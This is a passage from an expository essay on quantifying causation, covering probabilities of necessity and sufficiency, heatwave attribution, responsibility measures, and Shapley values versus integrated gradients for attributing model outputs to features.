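The phrase "much less" in Lewis's test has no exact threshold, and an event can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it. Suppose turning the dial raises the chance of an explosion from 1 to 30 per cent, but too few clicks come to set off the bomb, and it explodes only because an accomplice lights a fuse. Turning the dial passes the test but did not cause the explosion. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, while a court deciding on the balance of probabilities needs to know how likely it is that the harm would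 not have happened without the alleged cause.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl defined two probabilities for different questions about uncertain causes. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency, or PS, is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred. A worker suing over an illness she developed after handling a chemical needs PN, while a regulator who wants to know what the chemical would do to healthy people needs PS.

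Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show when we can calculate them from ordinary statistics. Let P1 be the risk of illness among people exposed to the chemical and P0 the risk among people who were not. We need two assumptions:

- **No confounding.** The two groups would have had the same risk if their exposure had been the same, as in a randomised trial.
- **Monotonicity.** The chemical never protects anyone from the illness.

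Then

PN = 1 − P0/P1

PS = (P1 − P0)/(1 − P0)

If P1 is 0.03 and P0 is 0.01, PN is 2/3 and PS is about 0.02. The chemical was probably necessary for an exposed worker's illness, but exposing a healthy worker would very probably not have made her ill.

Sorting 10,000 imaginary workers by what would happen to them with and without the chemical shows where these numbers come from. In each of the last two columns, 300 workers would fall ill if all were exposed and 100 if none were.

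| How the worker responds | If the chemical protects nobody | If it protects as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | 100 | 0 |
| Ill only if exposed | 200 | 300 |
| Ill only if not exposed | 0 | 100 |
| Well either way | 9,700 | 9,600 |

In the first column, 200 of the 300 exposed workers who fall ill would have stayed well without the chemical, so PN is 2/3. In the second, all 300 would have stayed well, so PN is 1. Of the 9,900 workers who would be well without exposure, the chemical would make 200 ill in the first column and 300 in the second, so PS is about 0.02 or 0.03 respectively. Nobody can observe the same worker both exposed and unexposed, so the results of even a perfect trial would be consistent with both columns. Without assuming monotonicity, we can conclude only that PN lies between 2/3 and 1. Tian and Pearl prove that bounds of this kind are the narrowest the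 data allow.

Dropping monotonicity allows the chemical to protect some workers, and this can only raise PN here. If the chemical protects some workers, it must have made more of the others ill to produce the same total.

### When the groups differ

Confounding can make the simple formula's estimate of PN too high or too low. Suppose half the workforce handles the chemical, and those who do also smoke more. The exposed workers' risk is 0.03, and without the chemical it would have been 0.02, while the other workers' risk is 0.01. If the chemical protects nobody, PN is 1 − 0.02/0.03, or 1/3. The simple formula still gives 2/3, because it uses the 0.01 risk of the other workers, who smoke less.

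Tian and Pearl correct for this by combining two kinds of data. Records of who was exposed and who fell ill give the risks in the actual population. A trial, or an observational study that adjusts properly for smoking, gives the risk if nobody were exposed, which here is 0.015. Using both, we can work out what would have happened to the exposed workers had they not been exposed. When there is confounding, neither source constrains PN by itself, even if monotonicity holds.

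The same data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If the chemical protects nobody, removing it cannot increase the number of people who fall ill. The actual risk in this workforce is 0.02, so a trial in the same population that found a risk of 0.025 with nobody exposed would show that the chemical protects some people.

Epidemiologists often call 1 − P0/P1 the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider the name a mistake because the quantity is only a comparison of two observed risks until someone defends the causal assumptions. They add that the literature on attribution rarely states those assumptions.

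### When chance is part of the mechanism

In the table, each worker's response is fixed in advance, even if nobody knows it. This does not fit Lewis's bomb, where the outcome still depends on chance after we have specified every cause. Watson and Beckers (2026) work out PN and PS for such mechanisms in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*.

If there are no hidden causes and the illness is a matter of pure chance, an exposed worker's illness gives no information about what would have happened to her without the chemical. Her chance of illness would have been 0.01, so PN is 1 − P0, or 0.99, and PS is P1, or 0.03. Both figures lie within Tian and Pearl's bounds, as expected, because Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, chancy mechanisms allow exactly the same possibilities as deterministic ones.

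Further assumptions about chance can narrow the bounds. Suppose that hidden factors such as genes affect the risk, but that nobody's risk without the chemical is below 0.5 per cent or above 99.5 per cent. If there is still no confounding, Watson and Beckers's method puts PN between about 0.83 and 0.995, whether or not the chemical protects some workers. The 0.5 per cent is difficult to justify, since we cannot observe anyone's hidden risk directly.

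When an outcome depends on pure chance, a high PN does not show that an event was a cause. Suppose someone turns the dial down, lowering the chance of an explosion from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the bomb explodes. The probability that it would not have exploded with the dial left alone is 0.99. Hardly anyone would say that turning the dial down caused the explosion, and Lewis's definition correctly excludes it because it requires a cause to raise the chance of its effect.

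### Heatwaves

Climate scientists use the same formula to attribute extreme weather. P1 is the chance, in today's climate, of an event at least as severe as the one that occurred. P0 is the chance of such an event in a climate without human emissions. Scientists estimate P0 from models and historical records. They call 1 − P0/P1 the fraction of attributable risk.

Suppose a region now has a 10 per cent chance each year of a heatwave above some temperature, and would have had a 2 per cent chance without human emissions. The fraction of attributable risk is 0.8. If emissions never prevent such a heatwave, 0.8 is also the probability that emissions were necessary for this one. If emissions sometimes prevent one by changing wind patterns, 0.8 is only a lower bound. The probability of sufficiency is about 0.08, so emissions were far from enough to produce a heatwave in a given year.

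These figures change if we ask about a longer period. If the chances stay the same and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such heatwave in fifty years is 99.5 per cent with emissions and 64 per cent without. PN falls to 0.36, because a heatwave would probably have happened at some point anyway, while PS rises to 0.99. The first pair of figures is the right one for explaining why this summer was so hot, but the fifty-year pair is more useful to an engineer deciding whether a hospital will need cooling at some time in that period.

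The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for the speeding driver. A climate without human emissions is a suitable baseline for asking how humanity has affected the weather. For a claim against one company, we would have to remove only that company's emissions, and P0 would be much closer to P1.

### Doubling the risk

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a relative risk, P1/P0, of more than 2 before holding a defendant responsible. The threshold is 2 because if the exposure more than doubles the risk, then 1 − P0/P1 is more than one half, and the exposure was more probably than not necessary for the claimant's illness.

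A relative risk above 2, with no confounding, is a good reason to find for a claimant, but a lower relative risk is a poor reason to reject a claim. For example, if P1 is 0.03 and P0 is 0.02, the relative risk is only 1.5, but PN could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Tian and Pearl therefore call this threshold a conservative reading of "more probable than not".

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a further objection about timing. The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also harm people by making them ill sooner. Suppose that by the age of seventy, 150 of 10,000 workers exposed to a chemical have fallen ill, compared with 100 of 10,000 similar unexposed workers. The 50 extra cases are a third of the total, so a court that required the risk to double would reject every claim. But the chemical might also have brought on the other 100 illnesses ten years early,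 which would mean it harmed all 150 workers even though the totals at seventy would be the same.

As in Mr Barnett's case, the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. A court that compensates people for lost years of health should ask whether the worker would have been ill at that age. To answer, it needs to know how the chemical causes the disease as well as how many people became ill.

### Responsibility in a vote

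PN measures how likely it is that the outcome depended on the cause. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, which grades how close the outcome came to depending on it. Their degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause.

Suppose a committee of eleven elects someone by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference. But if five members had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. The smallest number of other votes that must change to make a voter's own vote decisive, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/6. If the actual vote was 6 to 5, k is 0 for each of the six voters in the majority, and each has a degree of responsibility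 of 1.

These degrees add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of the result. They do capture the idea that a voter in a landslide has some responsibility, but less than one whose vote was decisive. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which this account predicted people's judgments of responsibility better than competing models did. It also cites a group of database researchers who found that the formula ranked causes unintuitively and replaced it.

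Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations a person thought possible. A voter who thought a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote were equally likely would have a degree of blame of 7/12, whichever occurred.

The degree of responsibility does not depend on how likely the imagined changes are. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a similar problem for definitions of actual causation that require only that the effect depends on the cause when some set of facts is held fixed. If someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire, the match is a cause. It is equally a cause if she drops it two hundred feet away, it sets a passing squirrel's tail alight, and the squirrel runs to the pump. Most people would hold her less responsible for the second fire.

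### The bank that checked only men

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a graded measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), in a September 2026 preprint. Their main example is the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks credit only for male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it.

It seems clear that the bank rejected Alice's loan application because she is a woman. But her gender fails the but-for test, because if she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her for that. Her credit fails too, because the bank would have rejected her as a woman even if her credit had been good. This is preemption, with her credit as the backup. As with Suzy and Billy, the remedy is to add a witness set. If we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and suppose that she is a man, she gets the loan. Nothing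 we could hold fixed would make her credit a cause in the same way.

SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to a model's features, divides the blame equally in this case. Suppose that half of all applicants are men and half have good credit, independently, so that a quarter of applicants get loans. Learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the chance of a loan from a quarter to zero, and so does learning that the applicant has bad credit, so each feature receives half of the drop. A likelier explanation for this mistake than the one Urbaniak and colleagues give is that SHAP uses only the rule "a loan if male and creditworthy", which treats the two conditions alike and omits which one the bank applied first. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute the mistake to SHAP's reliance on correlations, but gender and credit are uncorrelated here.

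### Averaging over what we hold fixed

To calculate graded scores, the preprint makes the bank's procedure probabilistic. The bank now checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and it still rejects anyone it does not check. A man who fails the check gets a loan 5 per cent of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10 per cent of the time.

PN now ranks the factors in the wrong order. If Alice had been a man with bad credit, her chance of a loan would have been 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. If she had been a woman with good credit, it would have been 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. These figures are for women with bad credit, but for rejected women in general, PN for gender is 0.43, because many of them had good credit and would have got a loan as men.

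Part of the problem is that this calculation leaves open whether the bank checked Alice's credit. If we know it did not, we should include that in the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. PN for credit then falls to 0, since better credit would not have led the bank to check it, and PN for gender is about 0.044. Gender now correctly ranks above credit, but its score is still very low because a man with bad credit would nearly always have been rejected too, and only a witness set can account for that backup cause.

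PCI averages results over many combinations of changes and witnesses. For each combination, it runs the causal model twice with the same background conditions. The first run keeps the chosen factors at their actual values to test whether the actual outcome follows, and the second changes them to test whether the outcome changes. In the most likely case, the bank did not check Alice but would have checked her if she were a man. For this case, the table shows her chance of a loan after each change.

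| What we change | Nothing held fixed | "No failed check" held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.05 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each of the six combinations has the same weight. A factor's score counts only the combinations that include it, so gender scores (0.05 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6, or 0.51, and credit scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. After averaging over the other cases too, the scores are 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit. The preprint's final figures are lower, at 0.263 and 0.199, because its worked example also multiplies by the two-thirds probability of choosing a combination that includes the factor. The averages already include that probability, but multiplying by it again does not change the order. Without the witness, credit would rank first, with 0.240 to gender's 0.210.

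The size of the gap depends on which combinations we include. In the table, credit's whole score comes from the row in which gender changes too. If we changed only one factor at a time, gender's score would be about four times credit's instead of about 1.3 times. Urbaniak and colleagues let the user choose the combinations and recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same under different choices. Here gender scores higher than credit either way, so the ranking is better supported than the exact scores.

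### Checks and limits

In the preprint's tests, PCI agreed with the theory of actual causation on all ten comparisons in an artificial model that included overdetermination, preemption and an irrelevant variable. An exact search for actual causes ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI could handle between 73 and 145 within an hour, depending on the settings. PCI identified the right causes more than 85 per cent of the time up to at least 60 variables. In a simulated epidemic where the but-for test could not distinguish between lockdown and masks, PCI gave lockdown about twice as much responsibility, and lockdown ranked first in 18 of 20 simulated cases.

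The researchers also applied PCI to a working model that values houses. Nobody knows the correct attribution for that model, so the researchers accept that this test shows only that the method can run on a large model.

Another of their examples raises a doubt about what the scores mean. One enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another empties his canteen. In one version he drinks first and the poison kills him, and PCI gives the poisoner 1/3 and the other enemy 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues then suppose that the poison is fatal only one time in ten and add a variable for whether it was fatal. The poisoner's score falls to 5/24, which they count as a success because an unreliable method of killing should carry less responsibility. But they calculate the score assuming that the poison was fatal, so the one-in-ten probability is not used. The score falls because the extra variable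 creates more possible witness sets, and it would have fallen just as far if the poison were always fatal.

In their preprint, Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge other limits. PCI needs a complete causal model that can simulate counterfactual outcomes, and the scores will not show whether that model is wrong. If only one witness set among very many shows the dependence, finding it by sampling can take as long as searching them all. Users must also decide which factors to vary, which alternative values to consider and how often to use each combination. The researchers admit that users without a firm view on these questions have no principled default, and that a bad choice can change which factor scores highest without any sign of error.

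## Dividing one outcome among several causes

Neither Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility nor PCI scores have to add up to 1. But dividing a bill, a prize or an award of damages requires shares that add up to the whole. We can find such shares by removing each cause in turn and crediting it with whatever is lost, but only if the causes act separately.

If a fire needs both a petrol leak and a lit match, the leak and the match each get credit for the whole fire, as in the earlier toy model with two features. If two people drop lit matches on the petrol and either match would have been enough, the fire is overdetermined, and neither match gets any credit.

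We could instead start from nothing and add each cause by itself, but that reverses the results. The leak and the match each get no credit, because neither starts a fire alone. On a floor already covered in petrol, each of the two matches gets credit for the whole fire. A cause's contribution depends on which other causes are already present.

### Averaging over orders

If we add the causes one at a time and credit each with the change it makes, the credits always sum to the total change, but they depend on the order. When the fire needs both the leak and the match, whichever comes second gets all the credit. When either of two matches is enough, the first gets it all. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who was studying games in which players cooperate, proposed averaging over every possible order. This gives each cause half the credit in both cases, so nobody can tell from the shares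 alone whether the fire needed both causes or only one.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out the general formula. Let n be the number of causes, and let v(S) be the outcome when only the causes in the group S are present, measured from the outcome when none are. The Shapley value of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

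where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. They can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the causes after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

For example, suppose there are a leak and two matches, and a fire needs the leak and at least one match. These three causes can be added in six orders. The leak completes the conditions for a fire in the four orders where at least one match comes before it, so its share is 2/3. Each match completes them only in the one order where it comes after the leak and before the other match, so its share is 1/6. The but-for test would count only the leak as a cause.

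The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness**, also called efficiency. The shares add up to the total change in the outcome.
- **Symmetry.** Two causes that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy.** A cause that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** If one outcome is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

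We can see why by splitting the fire into joint effects, each of which appears only when every member of some group of causes is present. The leak and the first match have a joint effect of 1, and so do the leak and the second match. All three together have a joint effect of −1, because the two pairs would otherwise count the same fire twice. For each joint effect, causes outside the group get nothing by the dummy axiom, members get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares sum to the joint effect by completeness. By linearity, we can then add up each cause's shares. The leak gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each match gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Any outcome with finitely many causes can be split this way, so the axioms allow only one answer.

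Without symmetry, we could always add the causes in the same order. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1. If we always add the third feature last, it gets all the credit and the other two get none. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to refute Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's claim, in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, that symmetry follows from the paper's other conditions.

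To apply the Shapley value to a model, we have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The examples below use the version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its value from the baseline input.

### From whole steps to small ones

Averaging over orders soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, calculate that the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image have about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ takes much less computation to calculate. It measures the rate at which the output F changes when feature xᵢ changes slightly.

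A gradient at the input can miss what a feature did on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose that the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at the input is 0, so the only feature gets no credit even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. This violates an axiom that they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get some credit.

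Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole route from baseline to input. Here, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the length of the route, 2, gives the feature the correct credit of 1.

With several features, they all move together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The credit for feature i is

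IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α is the fraction of the route covered so far. The method satisfies completeness because, at each point on the route, the features' contributions add up to the rate at which the output is changing. Adding these changes over the whole route gives F(x) − F(x′).

The formula comes from the economics of cost sharing, where Robert Aumann and Shapley published it in 1974. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how to derive it from the Shapley value by cutting each feature's move into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate cause. If all these steps are taken in a random order, then at any given moment all the features will usually have completed about the same fraction of their steps. As m grows, nearly all orders stay close to the straight line, so for a smooth function the average over orders approaches the integral.

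Suppose we want to divide the cost of tiling a square room between the price of tiles per square metre, x₁, and the length of the room's side, x₂. The cost is x₁x₂². Let both variables be 1, and compare this with a baseline where both are 0. The ordinary Shapley value changes each variable from 0 to 1 in a single step and averages its effect over the two possible orders. In either order, the first change leaves the cost at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each variable gets 1/2.

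Now let each feature move in m steps. Any given step of the price is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of the side's steps, up to m. Averaging over these possibilities gives the price a share of

(2m + 1)/(6m)

The price's share is 1/2 for one step, 5/12 for two and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of steps m grows. The integral gives the same limit. On the straight line both features equal α, so the gradient for the price is x₂² = α², which integrates to 1/3. For the side, it is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for smooth models.

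### Where the two methods disagree

Suppose a workshop has x₁ car bodies and x₂ engines, so it can build min(x₁, x₂) cars. With one body and three engines, it can build one car. From a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values give the bodies and the engines 1/2 each, because whichever is added second makes the car possible. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), along which there are always three times as many engines as bodies. Extra engines never help on this line, so the bodies get 1 and the engines get 0.

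Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". The integrated gradients answer suits a manager who wants to know what is limiting production. But a feature can get no credit and still pass the but-for test, as the engines do here, since there would have been no car without them.

If the workshop has three engines and increases the number of bodies from two to four, it can build three cars instead of two. But under integrated gradients, the credit for the bodies falls from 2 to 0, because engines are now the scarcer part. This violates an axiom from economics called demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it should not lower its credit. Shapley values satisfy this axiom, and in this example the credit for the bodies rises from 1 to 1.5.

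When the numbers of bodies and engines are equal, integrated gradients gives no attribution, because the straight line runs along the kink where the scarcer part changes and the gradient does not exist. Just to either side of the kink, one part or the other gets all the credit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, warn more generally that in networks with such kinks, a small change in the input can greatly change the attributions.

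Shapley values can also produce odd results. Suppose two people invest 5 and 1 in a project that returns the cube of the total investment, so it returns 216. Shapley values assign them 170 and 46. The smaller investor gets 46 per unit invested and the larger gets 34, even though the units are interchangeable. Integrated gradients assigns them 180 and 36, which is 36 per unit for both.

| Model and input (baseline of zeros) | Lost without x₁ | Lost without x₂ | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
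|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂² at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | 215 | 91 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

For the minimum of two features with input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, and they interpret the negative value as the second feature pulling the minimum down. By their own definition, each feature gets 1/2, so there is no negative value to interpret.

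Belahcen and Mussard call 1/3 and 2/3 the "ground truth" for x₁x₂², and the equal split biased. This assumes that the straight line is the right standard, which is the question at issue in choosing between the two methods. The tiled room shows why the assumption is doubtful. If we describe the room by its area z instead of its side, the cost is x₁z, and integrated gradients gives the price and the area 1/2 each. The share for the room's size drops from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither the room nor the bill has changed. Shapley values give 1/2 each under both descriptions.

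Belahcen and Mussard's experiments are more useful as evidence of how often the choice of rule matters. They took 138 loan applicants whom a model had scored low, changed a few of each applicant's features, and used both equal splitting and small steps to divide the improvement in score among those features. The two rules ranked the features differently for 17 applicants, or 12.3 per cent. In a heart disease example, equal splitting gave cholesterol a credit of +0.0034 for one joint effect, while small steps gave it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive value a sign error that their method corrects. It is safer to say that the sign depends on the method, so a doctor should not rely on either figure alone.

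### Friedman's theorem and its limits

Both methods are path methods, which follow a route from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the change in output caused by changing that feature along the way. Integrated gradients uses the straight route. Shapley values average the credits over the n! routes that change one feature at a time.

In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), the economist Eric Friedman proved that a large class of cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. In his setting, F is the cost of meeting several people's demands, and each attribution is one person's bill. The cost is zero when there is no demand, higher demand never reduces it, and no bill is negative. As Lundstrom and colleagues state the theorem, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom in this setting are exactly the averages of path methods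 whose routes are monotone, meaning that no feature's value reverses direction along the route.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks in 2017. They claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Some methods violate it by passing credit back through a network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where every feature is 1 and the baseline is all zeros. One such method gives x₃ a credit of 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

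The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal credit whenever swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Together, the two claims seemed to show that anyone who accepts a few reasonable axioms and wants a single path must use integrated gradients.

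Lundstrom and colleagues found that the first claim is false. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so some of its attributions have to be negative. Once we drop the rule against negative shares, routes that turn back also satisfy the axioms. For example, let F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Take a route that goes once around the square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), before going through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The second feature rises twice while x₁ is 1 and gains 1 each time, and the first loses 1 when it falls while x₂ is 1. The shares are therefore −1 and 2, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. No average of monotone routes could give these shares, because x₁ gets a negative share even though raising it never lowers the output.

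Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative share if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. Friedman's theorem then holds for smooth networks. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the total output non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the total, and then uses linearity to subtract the added part. They also prove the result for common networks with kinks, wherever the attributions exist. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods of some kind.

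The symmetry claim is false too. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that a method can take the straight path whenever the symmetry axiom applies and a different path otherwise. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values, so it places no restriction on inputs such as (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Lerma and Lucas accept that their counterexample is artificial and don't see it as a reason to give up straight paths.

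### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the argument for uniqueness. They prove that integrated gradients is:

1. the only method following a single monotone route that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance;
2. the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality;
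3. the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity;
4. the only method that divides products of powers in proportion to their exponents and satisfies a continuity condition.

Affine scale invariance means that attributions do not change when we shift or rescale a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It fills the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, because it lets us rescale any problem so that every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of these features, since their values are equal, and so the route must be the straight line. Affine scale invariance does not cover measuring the room by its area instead of its side, because squaring a length does more than shift or rescale it.

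The cubed investment helps explain the next two results. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit must be proportional to its amount. For the two investments, this requires the split of 180 and 36 that integrated gradients gives. Symmetric monotonicity says that if the output is at least as sensitive to one feature as to another everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change. The project's return is equally sensitive to both investments, so they must get the same credit per unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors than for the inputs of a model.

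The fourth result starts with simple products and divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁x₂², the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, they are 100/101 and 1/101, while Shapley values still give each variable half, a split Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive. The continuity condition extends the rule to any function closely approximated by sums of such products. This result covers only very smooth functions. The other three also cover networks with kinks where integrated gradients exists, although symmetric monotonicity then needs either a modified definition or the addition of non-decreasing positivity.

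Each of these results requires a condition that Shapley values do not meet. The first excludes them only because it requires a single route, and Shapley values average over many. They do satisfy symmetry and affine scale invariance. The other three results exclude them by requiring proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or the rule about exponents. Sundararajan and Najmi report that in cost sharing, replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity makes the Shapley method the only one that meets the conditions.

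Many methods satisfy the axioms that most people accept. Schut and colleagues describe a family of methods that differ in how many features move together at each stage. Moving one feature at a time gives Baseline Shapley, and moving them all at once gives integrated gradients. Every method in the family satisfies the same eight axioms, including completeness, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they suggest using their less common axioms to decide when integrated gradients is suitable.

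Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attribution inside neural networks, argues for a different extra axiom. The activations in a layer form a list of numbers, which we can describe using different axes. Under this axiom, if we rotate the axes so that the activations lie along just one of them, that direction should get all the credit. Only the straight route from zero guarantees this, because any other route also moves along other axes. This is a good reason to use integrated gradients inside a network, where the axes may have no special meaning, but a weaker one when the features are a borrower's age and income. The post also cites Friedman's theorem without the extra axiom that networks require, so its claim of uniqueness needs the same correction.

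These theorems show how to divide the difference in output between a given input and a given baseline, but not which baseline to use. If we compare the tiled room with a room of no size at the same tile price, the side gets all the credit, whereas the price gets it all if the comparison is a room of the same size with free tiles. Both attributions satisfy every axiom, and Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

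### Do interacting causes have shares?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that an outcome may not be divisible among its causes. The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised it in 1974 in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. Lewontin was criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment using the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its sources.

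Variation across a population is a poor guide to each cause's share of a single outcome. Suppose a plant's yield equals the quality of its seed multiplied by the amount of water it gets. In one field, every plant gets 10 units of water, and the seeds have a quality of 1 or 2. In another, every seed has a quality of 2, and the plants get 5 or 10 units of water. Yields are 10 or 20 in both fields, but the variation comes entirely from the seeds in the first and entirely from the water in the second. Yet both fields contain plants with a seed quality of 2 and 10 units of water, and these plants grew in the same way. The analysis of variance correctly describes each field, but we can't use it to work out how much of one plant's yield was due to its seed.

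The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the objection in 1988 by comparing plants with particles. When gravity and an electrical force act on a particle, each contributes a definite part of its acceleration, because physics has a rule for adding forces. No similar rule exists for adding the contributions of a seed and the water it gets. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, considers several of Lewontin's points correct and still under-appreciated. Taylor (2006) is more critical of Lewontin's examples, which he says blur the line between statistical effects and measurable factors.

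Shapley values do not depend on how the rest of a field varies, so they avoid the problem with the two fields, but the objection about mortar and bricks still applies. Suppose we compare a plant that has a seed quality of 2 and 10 units of water with a baseline of 1 and 5. The yield rises by 15, from 5 to 20. Changing only the seed would add 5, and so would changing only the water. The remaining 5 appears only when both change. The equation and the baseline determine these three numbers, but nothing about the plant determines how to divide the joint 5. Shapley values and integrated gradients both happen to split it equally here, so each cause gets 7.5.

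The convention for dividing the joint effect therefore matters more in some cases than in others. If the yield were a sum instead of a product, there would be no joint effect, and each cause's share would be its separate effect. If the yield were a product and the baseline were zero seed quality and no water, changing only one would add nothing, so the whole yield would be a joint effect and both shares would depend on the convention.

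A defender of Shapley values can accept all this and reply that the shares are a fair way to divide a total rather than a discovered fact. People who share a taxi do not think there is a fact about which of them caused which part of the fare. They need a rule that covers the full fare and that each of them could accept in advance. The axioms give reasons to accept the Shapley rule, but people sometimes have good reasons to reject an axiom. For example, postal services often charge the same for rural and urban letters, although rural delivery costs more. City customers then pay towards costs they do not cause, which the dummy axiom is meant to prevent.

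This reply works well for costs and payments, but less well for explaining a model. Pixels have no interests, so giving one too little credit cannot be unfair. The dummy axiom is still clearly useful there, because crediting a feature that the model ignores would mislead people about the model. Completeness is harder to justify. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one reader rejects it as unnecessary and doubts that any sensible method can satisfy it. The counterargument is that without some constraint of this kind, the numbers hardly seem to be attributions at all.

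An insurer that itemises a premium needs the shares to add up to the total (completeness). An engineer deciding which feature to change does not, and would learn more from the features' separate and joint effects than from shares that merge them. Similarly, a bricklayer and a mortar mixer need to agree on shares if they are paid a single sum for a wall. If they want to build the next wall faster, they should ask how much time another bricklayer or another mixer would save.

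## What stands for an absent input to a model

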